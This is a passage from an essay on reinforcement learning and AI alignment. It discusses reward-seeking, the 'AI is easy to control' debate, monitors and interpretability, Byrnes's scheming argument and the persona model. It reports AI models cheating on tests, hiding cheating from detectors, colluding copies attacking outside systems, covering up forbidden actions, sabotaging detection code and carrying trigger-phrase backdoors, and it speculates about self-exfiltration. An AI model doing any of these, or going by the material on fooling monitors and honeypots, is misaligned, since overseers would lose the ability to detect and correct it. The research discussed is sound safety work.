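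Pretraining is the largest difference. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, points out that pretraining turns observation straight into behaviour, because the model learns to write what it reads. People also learn what to expect when they hear others speak, but to imitate the speakers they must move their own mouths, and Byrnes thinks they do this only when they want to. He also thought that language models' abilities came overwhelmingly from pretraining, with a growing share from reinforcement. Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then, so that balance may have shifted for skills such as programming. A model still gets most of its knowledge of chemistry, French or human manners from reading text in pretraining, without any reward.

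Behaviourists have done little to test the comparison. A behaviour analyst writing for the Association for Behavior Analysis International in 2025 described the resemblance as intentional but not necessarily a strict parallel. The writer looked for basic operant studies of AI systems, found none, and suggested starting with simple schedules. For instance, an experiment could test whether an AI system pauses after a reward on a fixed-ratio schedule, as a pigeon does. The update rule gives no particular reason to expect a pause, but a model trained on text about pigeons might produce one anyway, which would make the result hard to interpret.

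### Whether reward becomes the goal

Unlike a pigeon, which sees and tastes its grain, the model usually does not read its score. It writes a reply, and an algorithm then uses the score to alter the model. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner published an influential argument that such training shapes a system without making reward its goal.

Turner argued that a capable system trained by reinforcement need not come to want reward, and so need not seize control of whatever delivers it. He asked readers to imagine someone training a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the button is pressed, the robot's computations concern rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens those. Later the robot may work out what the button does. It could then press the button itself, but nothing has trained it to act for the sake of the button. Pressing it would also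 train the robot to press buttons instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

As a human parallel, Byrnes points out that many people avoid an addictive drug because they know how rewarding it would be. Their brains would register a large reward, but taking the drug would conflict with goals they already have.

Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, because training selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets its reward only when rubbish goes in the bin, a robot that cares about rubbish earns as much reward as one that cares about reward. He added that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly pursue food, love and status, and few think about their genes.

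Turner's argument is a good one against the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. Some of the disagreement was only about words, since training does search for policies that score well, whatever those policies themselves aim at. But the argument does not show that a system could never come to aim at reward. The rats that pressed the lever less once the pellets disgusted them had evidently been working for the pellets, so a learner can come to act to get its reinforcer when it knows what the reinforcer is.

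Turner's robot acquires other goals before it learns that reward exists. A pretrained language model has already learned about reward from text, so from the start of reinforcement learning it can reason about what its graders want. If that reasoning leads to high scores, the update rule will strengthen it. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) conceded that he had missed this in 2022 and now thought reward-seeking more likely. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

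He also denied that reward hacking had refuted his view. He argued that a model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended solution, which doesn't mean it wants the score itself. He cited an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which a model that could rewrite its own reward function did so in far less than 1% of trials.

Readers of Turner's follow-up raised several objections. One thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 already pursue reward in a weak sense, because they try to "solve the task" but treat the task as something closer to what gets scored than to what the user meant. Another found it quite plausible that AI systems would care about reward itself, since many people would stimulate their own reward circuits if they could do so reliably, and some take drugs to much the same effect. A third doubted that the distinction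 matters in practice, because a model in use ordinarily has no reward signal to pursue. This objection applies only if training ends before use begins, since a system that keeps learning from its users would have such a signal.

A robot trained only to collect rubbish needs no other goal to do well. A language model trains on mathematics, programming, conversation and much else, and working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore expect further training to favour this strategy. They accept Turner's point that a model can earn high rewards without any notion of reward, so they tested whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes what it does. In one test, a version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, broke a promise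 to finish a task 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks will score well, which the robot and its button gave little reason to expect. It does not meet Turner's test, because none of these models had to choose between a task and a bare number. The measurement also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some further purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) adds that reward hacking is distinct from reward-seeking, since a model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit without thinking about reward.

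By 2026, the dispute was mostly about particular models rather than what follows from the definition of reinforcement learning. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports signs of motives resembling reward-seeking but rates several similar motives as at least as plausible. Others had told a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning that the model was merely seeking reward on the task in front of it. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the researcher said the right conclusion was "we can't tell what it is".

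## What an AI trainer controls that no one could control in a person

The developers of a model such as o3 have powers over it that Skinner never had over a pigeon, let alone a person. They write its reward function, choose everything it learns from, score everything it does in training, and can restore an earlier copy. They can also repeat a test thousands of times, record all the activity inside the model, and change its weights directly. No human society could come as close to Skinner's ideal of a controller who arranges every outside cause of behaviour. Some of these powers are much more complete than others. Developers can restore an earlier copy perfectly, but they understand far less of a model's internal activity than they can record.

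### Rewards and experiences

Parents decide whether a child gets sweets or praise, but not how much the child enjoys them, and no upbringing could make a child enjoy hunger. An AI developer writes the reward function, which sets both when the program is rewarded and how much each reward counts. If the developer of a Go program swapped the scores for winning and losing, the same training would produce a program that was very good at losing.

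A developer has complete control over the reward, which can be any function a computer can calculate, but much less control over whether it expresses what the developer wants. "Win the game" is easy to write as a calculation, but nobody knows how to write "be honest" or "do what the user really wants". Developers use substitutes, such as a reward model that predicts people's choices or a set of tests for a program, and the model being trained learns whatever scores well on the substitute.

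A developer also controls what the model learns from. Soviet children learned things from friends and the black market that the state did not teach them, but a model in training gets only the text and tasks that the developer's programs supply. But pretraining uses trillions of words, and programs choose most of them, so a model can learn from text that no one at the company has seen. After release, users write the prompts, and the model may read web pages written by strangers.

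Developers can also lose control of a model's surroundings by accident. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

In AI training, a program scores every answer the model gives. A child who misbehaves unseen may still get praise, and even the staff of the START prison programme could not score everything prisoners did. An AI developer can collect more scores in an afternoon than those staff gave in 18 months. However, the program can miss errors, and it scores a wrong answer as highly as a right one when it cannot tell them apart.

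### Copies and repeated tests

A developer who reloads a saved copy of a model gets exactly the old weights, with no trace of anything that happened since. A parent can't return a child to an earlier state in this way. Extinction doesn't do it either, since Bouton's rats still had their old habit when they moved to another box. Reloading is the most complete of the developer's powers, but it helps only if someone notices that training has gone wrong and has a copy from before it did. A fault that began in pretraining will be in every later copy. Restoring an old copy also discards anything useful the model has learned since, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

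Saved copies also let a developer repeat a test. Facing the lollipop in *Walden Two* once changes a child before any second test, but a model with fixed weights can start every test with no memory of the last one. The torturer in Chomsky's example could not find out how the astronomer would behave without a threat, whereas a developer can put copies of one model in thousands of situations, with and without the threat, and compare what they do.

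Even thousands of tests can miss rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could still produce up to about 300 failures a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

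### Access to the inside

Skinner hoped for an amplifier that would pick up silent speech. AI developers have a much better instrument, because they can record every number that a model calculates while it writes a reply. Brain researchers can record only a small fraction of a person's neurons at once. But nobody can interpret the model's numbers well, so a developer may have all of them and still not know whether the model is trying to deceive the user.

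Developers can also change any weight in a model, whereas nobody can rewire a person's brain connection by connection. At each step of reinforcement learning, an algorithm calculates and makes such changes. Editing by hand is harder because the same weights serve many purposes, so a developer has to know which ones to change and what else the change will affect. AI has begun to help with this. According to *AI #193*, a 2026 newsletter, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can directly and usefully edit the weights of language models.

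### The argument that AI is easy to control

In 2023 two AI researchers, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, cited these powers in their essay "AI is easy to control" to argue that AI systems, even ones more capable than people, would remain much more controllable than people are. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Belrose had already made part of this case, called the "white box argument", in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*.

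Pope and Belrose wrote that if we could observe and modify everything in a person's brain, an algorithm could calculate exactly which changes would produce the behaviour we want. We cannot do this, so we bring up children with examples, rewards and punishments, and they sometimes rebel by doing the opposite. Developers can observe and modify everything in an AI system, so Pope and Belrose called it a white box.

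Some readers took this as a claim to understand what goes on inside a model. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* replied that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding them. Steven Byrnes wanted everyone to stop using the term. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he granted that developers can view and adjust every weight in a language model, while even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to do the same. But he thought it might take decades to explain why a model wrote "apple" rather than "banana". Pope told one critic that the term had almost nothing to do with understanding. He argued that adjusting a system's insides directly gives better control than working from outside, even for someone who has no idea how the system works. Developers can apply the update rule without understanding the model, but the rule only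 makes high-scoring replies more likely, so it gives them control over only what they score.

Pope and Belrose also argued that since crude child-rearing methods usually produce reasonably decent adults, much better methods should succeed with AI. Byrnes gives most of the credit to children's inherited drives. He thinks saying that we shape children into kind adults is almost as absurd as saying that we shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. He agrees with Pope and Belrose that these drives are fairly simple. He guesses that the part behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what that code is. A reward model does not supply it either, because such a model predicts what adults prefer. It may capture an adult's sense of humour without containing anything like the drive that makes a baby laugh.

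Pope and Belrose also argued that training would remove a secret plan to kill people, because the plan takes up some of the model's circuitry and training would convert that circuitry to something that improves the score. Byrnes objected that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite it. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* objects more directly that a system with goals unrelated to ours may work out that it needs a high score for now, and training will then make it better at scoring without changing its goals.

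The mathematics partly supports this objection. If a secret plan doesn't affect any output during training, the update rule won't specifically remove it, though other changes might damage it by accident. Pope and Belrose are probably right about plans that interfere with the model's work, but their argument is much weaker for a plan that doesn't interfere until the model is in use.

Another part of the case was that developers control a system's surroundings and can repeat experiments on it. Byrnes doubted that controlling what a system sees matters so much if it can discover something important just by thinking, as a physicist might while staring into space. Belrose replied that developers can cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself, or return it to an earlier state. Byrnes also pointed out that a system that keeps learning is no longer quite the one developers tested, even if it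 has only read the morning newspaper since. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought this was too strong. Sotala argued that someone who had spent a year testing a person, with access to their mind and the power to reset their memory, would still predict most of that person's behaviour after the person read the newspaper.

Byrnes agreed about the newspaper but said the better comparison was with how a person's values change over years. He expects companies to want general-purpose systems that learn each new job as they do it, much as the founder of a start-up must learn about hiring, zoning laws and office supplies. No standard test could cover everything they might learn. Belrose proposed letting such systems learn in various environments during the tests. This would reveal quick changes, but a developer who wants to know what five years of work will do to a system may have to wait or find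 a way to speed the work up.

Pope and Belrose thought human values would be easy to teach. They argued that children learn these values within a few years and almost everyone in a society understands them, so they cannot be very complex, and an AI system could learn them before it became powerful. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* accepts that an AI system will understand what people want but denies that this will make it care. In a discussion of the earlier essay, Belrose had argued that internalising a goal means something like continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the problem is generalisation. This is close to Skinner's definition of wanting, and it leaves a developer in much the same position as the torturer with the astronomer, because knowing what the model wants requires knowing how it would act in situations no one has tried.

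Pope and Belrose suggested that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next, which would extend the argument to systems more capable than people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought this would work if each generation could make sure that the next was well aligned. But if developers could only prevent each generation from causing a catastrophe while it worked for them, the systems might behave well only until they reached work that people could not check. Developers could then no longer rely on one generation to help control the next.

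The AI researcher Sam Marks accepted most of the advantages on Pope and Belrose's list but rejected their conclusion. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, he agreed that developers have better access to a model's insides than anyone has to a person's, more control over its training and rewards, and better ways to find out which methods work. But he argued that evaluators can reward only what looks good to them. If a model can earn a higher score by hiding subtle errors, more precise training will teach it to hide them more reliably. Marks added that the deception could appear suddenly, because training cannot reward a model for tricking its overseers until it is clever enough to trick them.

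Marks also disputed Pope and Belrose's claim that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, are a method of controlling AI. Marks replied that if a developer wants a model never to write anything racist, and a user can easily make it do so, the developer has failed to control it, even though the user has succeeded. Many people may try to control a released model, as they may a child, and the developer who trained it does not always succeed.

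Byrnes's broadest criticism was that the essay relied on facts about language models and would not apply to AI trained very differently. Belrose flatly denied this, saying the arguments hold wherever developers adjust a system's insides directly. Byrnes also thought an easy method would not be enough, because some people would not use it. Some would deliberately build systems with strong goals of their own, to make money, win a war or just see what happened.

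Evidence since 2023 counts against Pope and Belrose's claim that AI is "easy" to control. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. The developers had all the listed powers over these models. A person with the same abilities might be even harder to control, so Pope and Belrose's comparison with people may still hold, but it is less reassuring than they expected.

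### Rewarding thoughts as well as acts

A grader who sees only results cannot tell whether a model that performs well also has good motives. Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on outward behaviour and its results, and he argues that such rewards tend to produce scheming. Grain for a peck and a point for passing a program's tests are both behaviourist rewards. A controller who could reward thoughts would have a much better chance of controlling motives. With that ability, Dr Lawrence, who could detect only that Abigail hurt people, could have rewarded her for enjoying cruelty.

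Byrnes thinks people's brains already reward thoughts, as when a child enjoys a defiant idea that no parent knows about. To do something similar with a model, a developer would have to decide which thoughts to reward or punish and collect examples of them. The developer would then need a detector that recognises those thoughts in the model's internal activity, and a rule that combines the detector's output with the task score, but the update rule could stay the same. A reply that solved the problem might still lose points because the model had planned to mislead the user while working on it.

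Any mistake in the detector becomes part of the reward. If it confused thinking about deception with intending to deceive, training would punish a model for wondering whether an email was a scam. That might produce a model that was no more honest but much easier to fool. If the detector misses some kinds of deception, training will favour those kinds.

The formula from the last chapter shows how serious this can be. Suppose that a model starts out cheating on a problem 10% of the time and solving it honestly otherwise, and that a detector catches 99% of the cheating. The reward is 0 for honest work, 1 for cheating that the detector misses, and −1 for cheating that it catches. With β at 0.2, the best policy cheats about 14% of the time, and the detector now catches less than 1% of that cheating. Without the detector, the model would cheat about 94% of the time, so the detector has prevented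 most of the cheating. But the developers would see almost none of what was left, and might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for thoughts of cheating in its written reasoning could teach it to keep cheating without writing about it. Written reasoning is a form of output, so it can change while the decision behind it stays the same. A detector that reads the model's internal activity may be harder to evade, since the model can't plan without some internal activity. But training can also change how that activity encodes a plan, so a detector built for the old encoding may miss the new one.

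Developers can avoid some of this by using the detector only to monitor a model, not to reward it. The model then gets no direct training to evade the detector, but the developers can no longer reward thoughts. They also still have to respond when the detector flags something. If they retrain the model until the flags stop, they again favour models that the detector fails to catch, though much more slowly than if the detector affected every score.

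### How well developers can read a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model's internal numbers mean and how they produce its behaviour. With the simplest tool, a linear probe, they take the average pattern of activity when a model is dealing with a subject such as cats, then check how closely later activity matches it. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the field first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, and in 2023 had some success matching concepts to combinations of neurons in a very small model. The method worked much less well on real language models. Different teams got different maps of the same model, and a pattern that seemed to mean "God" could also appear in text logically unrelated to God. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

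Single neurons may be easier to understand than researchers believed. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on this work, argues that it is an important advance but is unlikely to solve interpretability soon. Knowing what each neuron does would not by itself reveal what the whole model is doing, just as knowing every employee's job would not reveal what a large company was planning.

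Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from trying to work out a model's whole mechanism to solving particular safety problems. In December 2026 Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the company needs answers sooner. Its researchers now mostly want results that can help with safety within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

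Researchers have had more success translating internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model. The first describes a pattern of activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported these findings.

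This training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could settle on a private code, or on descriptions that mislead a human reader but still help the second copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, so this does not seem to be the usual result. Still, developers who used the tool to reward honest thoughts would be relying on one application of reinforcement learning to correct another.

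Researchers can also look for concepts partway through a model's calculation with the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes in the activity there affect later stages. The lens averages these effects over a large amount of text, but some of the text adds enough noise to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that mostly ignores the noisiest cases and filters out words that appear in the readings for no good reason. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

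Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that put internal activity into words, though Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The need for them is growing because written reasoning is becoming less reliable for showing what models are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

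## Why rewarding behaviour does not settle what a model wants

Developers cannot yet reliably read a model's motives from its internal activity, so they have to infer them from its behaviour, and quite different motives can produce the same behaviour. Parents who punish stealing likewise cannot be sure whether a child has learned "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". With a model, one can state the problem exactly, because reinforcement changes it only through a score.

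### Two policies, one score

Suppose a model handles payments for a company. It could follow an honest policy, which never steals, or a careful thief's policy, which steals only when the model is certain that nobody will notice. If the grader catches every theft in training, and the model can tell that it will, the careful thief never finds a safe moment. Both policies take the same actions and earn the same reward in every training situation. The update rule uses only actions and scores, so it has no basis for favouring honesty over careful theft. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis equally well. The policies differ only in situations that training left out, such as a night when the auditing software is down.

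A grader that misses some thefts makes the problem worse. Suppose an unnoticed theft earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0, and a theft that the grader catches earns −P. If the chance of getting caught is p, a theft earns (1 − p) − pP on average, which is more than zero whenever p is below 1/(1 + P). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 1% for a penalty of 99. A heavier penalty makes theft rarer and the thief more careful, but it never makes honesty earn more than theft in a case that the grader is certain to miss. If the grader caught every theft, a model that steals only when it can get away with it would earn the same reward as an honest one.

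Two motives can earn the same reward without being equally likely. Which one a model ends up with depends on something else, such as what the model was like before reinforcement began or which policy training can reach more easily. AI researchers disagree mostly about what that other factor is and which motive it favours.

### Byrnes's argument that such rewards lead to scheming

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that behaviourist rewards, which ignore thoughts, will eventually produce AI that acts docile while looking for chances to do serious harm. He counts this as scheming even if the chance never comes and the AI always cooperates. He is writing mainly about a future kind of AI that learns much as a brain does, but he thinks the argument also applies to language models if their abilities come to depend overwhelmingly on reinforcement.

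Almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviourist by Byrnes's definition, including the score in a video game and the reward model that grades a chatbot's text. His next premise is that no such reward catches every violation. A model can learn to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it and losing reward, and some of its violations will be too subtle for the grader. Over training, the reward therefore always supports "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", but supports "follow the rules" only most of the time. Byrnes expects the model to end up with the motive that includes the exception.

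That requires a model that can learn the exception, and Byrnes thinks any powerful model will be able to. Game-playing programs can already learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. A preference for simple rules might favour plain honesty if the model had no evidence for the exception, but Byrnes thinks it does have such evidence, because it has been rewarded for sneaky violations.

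The last premise extends the argument from small violations to large ones. Byrnes compares the model to a little boy who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and then says he would like to go to outer space. His parents can easily keep him out of space, but to stop him wanting to go, they would have had to keep him off every hill and tree. Byrnes thinks an AI that has gained reward from trivial unnoticed violations will likewise like the idea of a big one. His usual example is an AI in a laboratory that would love to send a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power. The copy could help with almost anything the AI had come to want. If the AI wanted to write a great scientific paper, the copy could run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters.

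This premise needs the most support. Leaving a small flaw out of a report and seizing power in a foreign country are both ways of breaking a rule unnoticed, but they have little else in common. The boy's two wishes share a thrill he feels each time he climbs, while nobody knows what a model's minor violations have in common for the model. Byrnes grants that his general argument isn't conclusive, since training often fails to find a strategy that would raise the reward.

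### The prisoner who stays behind

A developer might try to train the bad motive away with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. The developer punishes the model each time it takes one, until it stops. Byrnes applies the same theory to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. One day a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners to a country that won't send them back. If punishment had removed his wish to escape, he would stay in the prison until the police came to lock him up again.

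A prisoner punished for failed escapes learns which escapes fail, but nobody expects him to stop wanting to escape. Byrnes makes the same point with someone who likes good scones and buys a bad one. That person learns something about the bakery but still likes good scones. Similarly, an AI that falls for a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave, will conclude that this opportunity was unsafe and will get better at telling safe ones from traps. Byrnes still wants developers to use honeypots to check what training has produced. Fear of traps may also deter an AI from misbehaving, though he expects very powerful AI to recognise them.

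Something similar happened to the rats that stopped pressing a lever in one box and started again in another. But the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone locked him up, so his example shows that punishment can leave an existing wish intact, not that a model has such a wish to begin with. For that, Byrnes relies on his claim that undetected violations create a desire for more.

### The case against Byrnes

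Some readers of Byrnes's essay thought its conclusion much too strong. One pointed out that a reward covers only what a model did over a limited period. A plot that takes years to succeed would never have been rewarded in training, so training gives the model no reason to want it. Byrnes replied that people make plans over much longer periods than any they have been rewarded over, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. Another reader expected the period covered by rewards to grow anyway, because many of the most valuable jobs for AI take months or years and don't divide easily into short tasks.

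The same critic objected that overseers, who can use AI assistants, only have to be good enough that the model in training can't exploit them systematically. He complained that Byrnes assumed the scheming model would be flawless but the assistants would not. Byrnes partly agreed and rewrote a passage to concede that capable assistants might keep a model from drifting very far towards scheming. He kept the narrower claim that a model which sometimes gains by breaking rules unseen will come to like doing so. But if the gains are rare and the model can't predict when they will come, breaking rules reduces its reward overall, and it isn't obvious why the model would come to like it.

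People look like a counterexample. Parents and teachers miss a great deal of bad behaviour, yet most adults would not rob a friend even if they were certain to get away with it. Byrnes answered that people's brains also reward and punish thoughts, so a person can feel ashamed of a plan that nobody else will hear about. A reader asked whether his argument doesn't apply equally to those inner rewards, since they must be imperfect too and a mind could learn to fake whatever sign of sincerity they respond to. Byrnes partly agreed. He had already said that the essay's main weakness was not explaining how the argument fails for inner rewards in people who are not psychopaths. The gap matters because the argument, if it applied to every imperfect reward, would predict far more human schemers than there are.

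The objection most relevant to existing systems is that chatbots have had years of reinforcement and do not seem to want to launch coups. Byrnes explains this by saying that training on people's preferences is a weak form of reinforcement that mostly makes a pretrained model more polite and relevant, and that it rewards short exchanges. He is more worried about training on answers that a program can check, which has produced models that lie and cheat. He thinks a model's good conduct comes largely from the human text in pretraining, and that adding more reinforcement dilutes that influence.

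The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts more weight on what pretraining supplies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He argues that evolution could not have made people want to pass on their genes as such, because for most of human history nobody had the concept of a gene. A language model has concepts of honesty and harm before it gets its first reward, so training can attach motives to them. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks early understanding makes caring more likely. He also thinks that even quite basic preference training has produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to new situations.

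Carlsmith also accuses pessimists of counting evidence on one side only. If a chatbot's bizarre outburst shows that alignment is hard, then chatbots' frequent good behaviour in unfamiliar situations should show that it is easier than some people feared. This is fair for ordinary requests, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence if an AI might, like a careful thief, behave well because it thinks somebody may be watching. He himself says that if AIs are smarter than people and have strange motives, relying on them to turn down chances for power is extremely dangerous.

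### Decker among the demons

In 2026 Scott Alexander published a second thought experiment, aimed at the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who had argued that making AI safe will resemble making aircraft safe. Aircraft engineers have no grand theory of crashes. They find a problem, such as metal fatigue in an engine, order inspections, and go on to the next one. Alexander asked whether this approach would work on Decker himself.

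In the story, Decker falls into Hell, where demons enslave him and put him to work on their grimoires and emails. They are immensely strong but very slow, and few are as clever as he is. They beat him when he makes mistakes and beat him harder when he tries to escape, so he stops doing both. Then he overhears that about ten thousand demons plan to make ten million copies of him and his friends, and to give the copies superhuman strength and access to the realm from which demons draw their power. He asks one demon after another how they will prevent a revolt. They answer that beatings have solved every problem so far, and that they will deal with new problems as they arise. When he asks the oldest and wisest demon whether the slaves might obey only while they are weak, the demon clubs him and says that Decker has now learned not to want to revolt.

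Byrnes's prisoner gets his chance by luck, but these demons are giving Decker his. All their evidence that beatings work comes from a time when he had no hope of winning, which they are about to change. The last beating is a further mistake because it punishes him for voicing a thought. It will teach him to stop telling demons what he thinks, and they will lose the one warning they had.

Decker can reply that he, unlike an AI, is a person. He arrives in Hell after a lifetime of wanting other things, whereas an aircraft wants nothing. Alexander answers that AI now falls somewhere between a person and an aircraft. He cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on a set of computer security problems, some of which were impossible. More than a thousand copies found a way to communicate, organised themselves to cheat, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that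 hosts AI models, hoping to learn how to fool the scorer. At least one of the models involved had gone through OpenAI's ordinary safety training.

The copies took steps to hide their cheating from the scorer but showed almost no interest in what people might think. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, regards the incident as very close to an attempted takeover. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says the two things missing were a view of people as obstacles and the ambition to take full control. He thinks current training produces models that want high scores and sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. The incident supports his view about scores better than it supports Byrnes's picture of an AI with plans for the outside world, because everything the copies are known to have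 done was to pass the test.

Alexander does not claim that punishment always fails. Some people stay honest in trades where honesty loses money. He thinks training might produce that kind of virtue in an AI, but he thinks developers have mostly worked on the easier problem of removing the misbehaviour they can see.

### Rewarded replies as evidence of character

A rival account starts from the characters in human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set it out for Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*, crediting the idea to many earlier writers. To predict the next words of a novel or a forum argument, a model in pretraining has to predict what people with particular beliefs and aims would say, so it becomes able to simulate a huge range of characters, including fictional robots. Developers then give it conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and reward some of the Assistant's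 replies. On this account, each rewarded reply is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and the trained model then plays the kind of character that would have given those replies.

Bayes's rule gives a simple picture of how training a narrow habit could change a model's whole character. To update the odds between two hypotheses, the rule multiplies them by how many times likelier the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious rather than honest, and that a malicious programmer would slip a security hole into someone's code half the time, while an honest one would do so by mistake only 0.5% of the time. Training on one reply with such a hole multiplies the odds by 100, to 100 to 99, or about a 50% chance of malice. A second such reply raises the chance to about 99%. These numbers are invented,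 and real training moves in far smaller steps.

The same calculation applies to the money-handling model. An honest bookkeeper and a careful thief are equally likely to leave the money alone when an auditor is watching, so rewarding that behaviour does not change the odds between them set by pretraining. The most hopeful reading is that those odds favour honesty, which would be true if most characters in human writing who behave honestly are in fact honest. But the Assistant is an AI, and many AIs in fiction are obedient until they can seize power. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and his co-authors think it very unlikely that later training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. For this reason they favour adding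 stories about admirable AIs to the training text.

The account also changes which replies trainers should reward. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep some instructions confidential. The chatbot can say that it has no instructions, or that it can't discuss them. A grader who cares only about secrecy would score both answers equally. Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding the denial will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

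They do not know how complete the persona account is. At one extreme, the model is like a computer running a simulation, with no aims beyond the character's. At the other, it has its own aims and plays the character as a disguise, so developers could infer little from a kind and honest Assistant about what the system will eventually do. The account does not clearly contradict Byrnes, because his argument concerns systems that get their abilities mostly from reinforcement, while the persona account describes systems that get most of theirs from human text. As developers add more reinforcement, language models become less like the systems the persona account describes best and more like those Byrnes fears.

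### Three experiments on what training teaches

The best evidence for the persona account comes from models whose behaviour changed in areas their training did not cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asks for help and the Assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. They then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers did things like praise enslaving humanity or give dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

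In a control experiment, the Assistant wrote the same kind of flawed code, but for a user who had requested it for a computer security class. That model almost never gave such answers, so the flaws in the code alone can't explain the result. Marks and colleagues think a person who hides a flaw in a stranger's program is probably malicious, while a person who supplies one for a class is just being helpful. Researchers later found an internal pattern in GPT-4o that grew stronger in the misaligned models and could be used to increase or reduce the bad behaviour. In ordinary text, the same pattern responds to quotations from morally dubious characters.

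Another of Betley's experiments is more worrying for anyone who hopes to test for motives. The researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, but almost only when the phrase was present. A developer who didn't know the phrase could have asked thousands of questions and found nothing wrong.

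These experiments trained models to imitate written examples rather than by reinforcement, and no developer would deliberately train a product on hidden security flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a study that came closer to normal practice. Its researchers took a pretrained model, gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, and trained it by reinforcement on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it began to do worse on every test of misalignment, although nobody had rewarded it for anything those tests measured. When the researchers had it work on code meant to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to appear well-intentioned.

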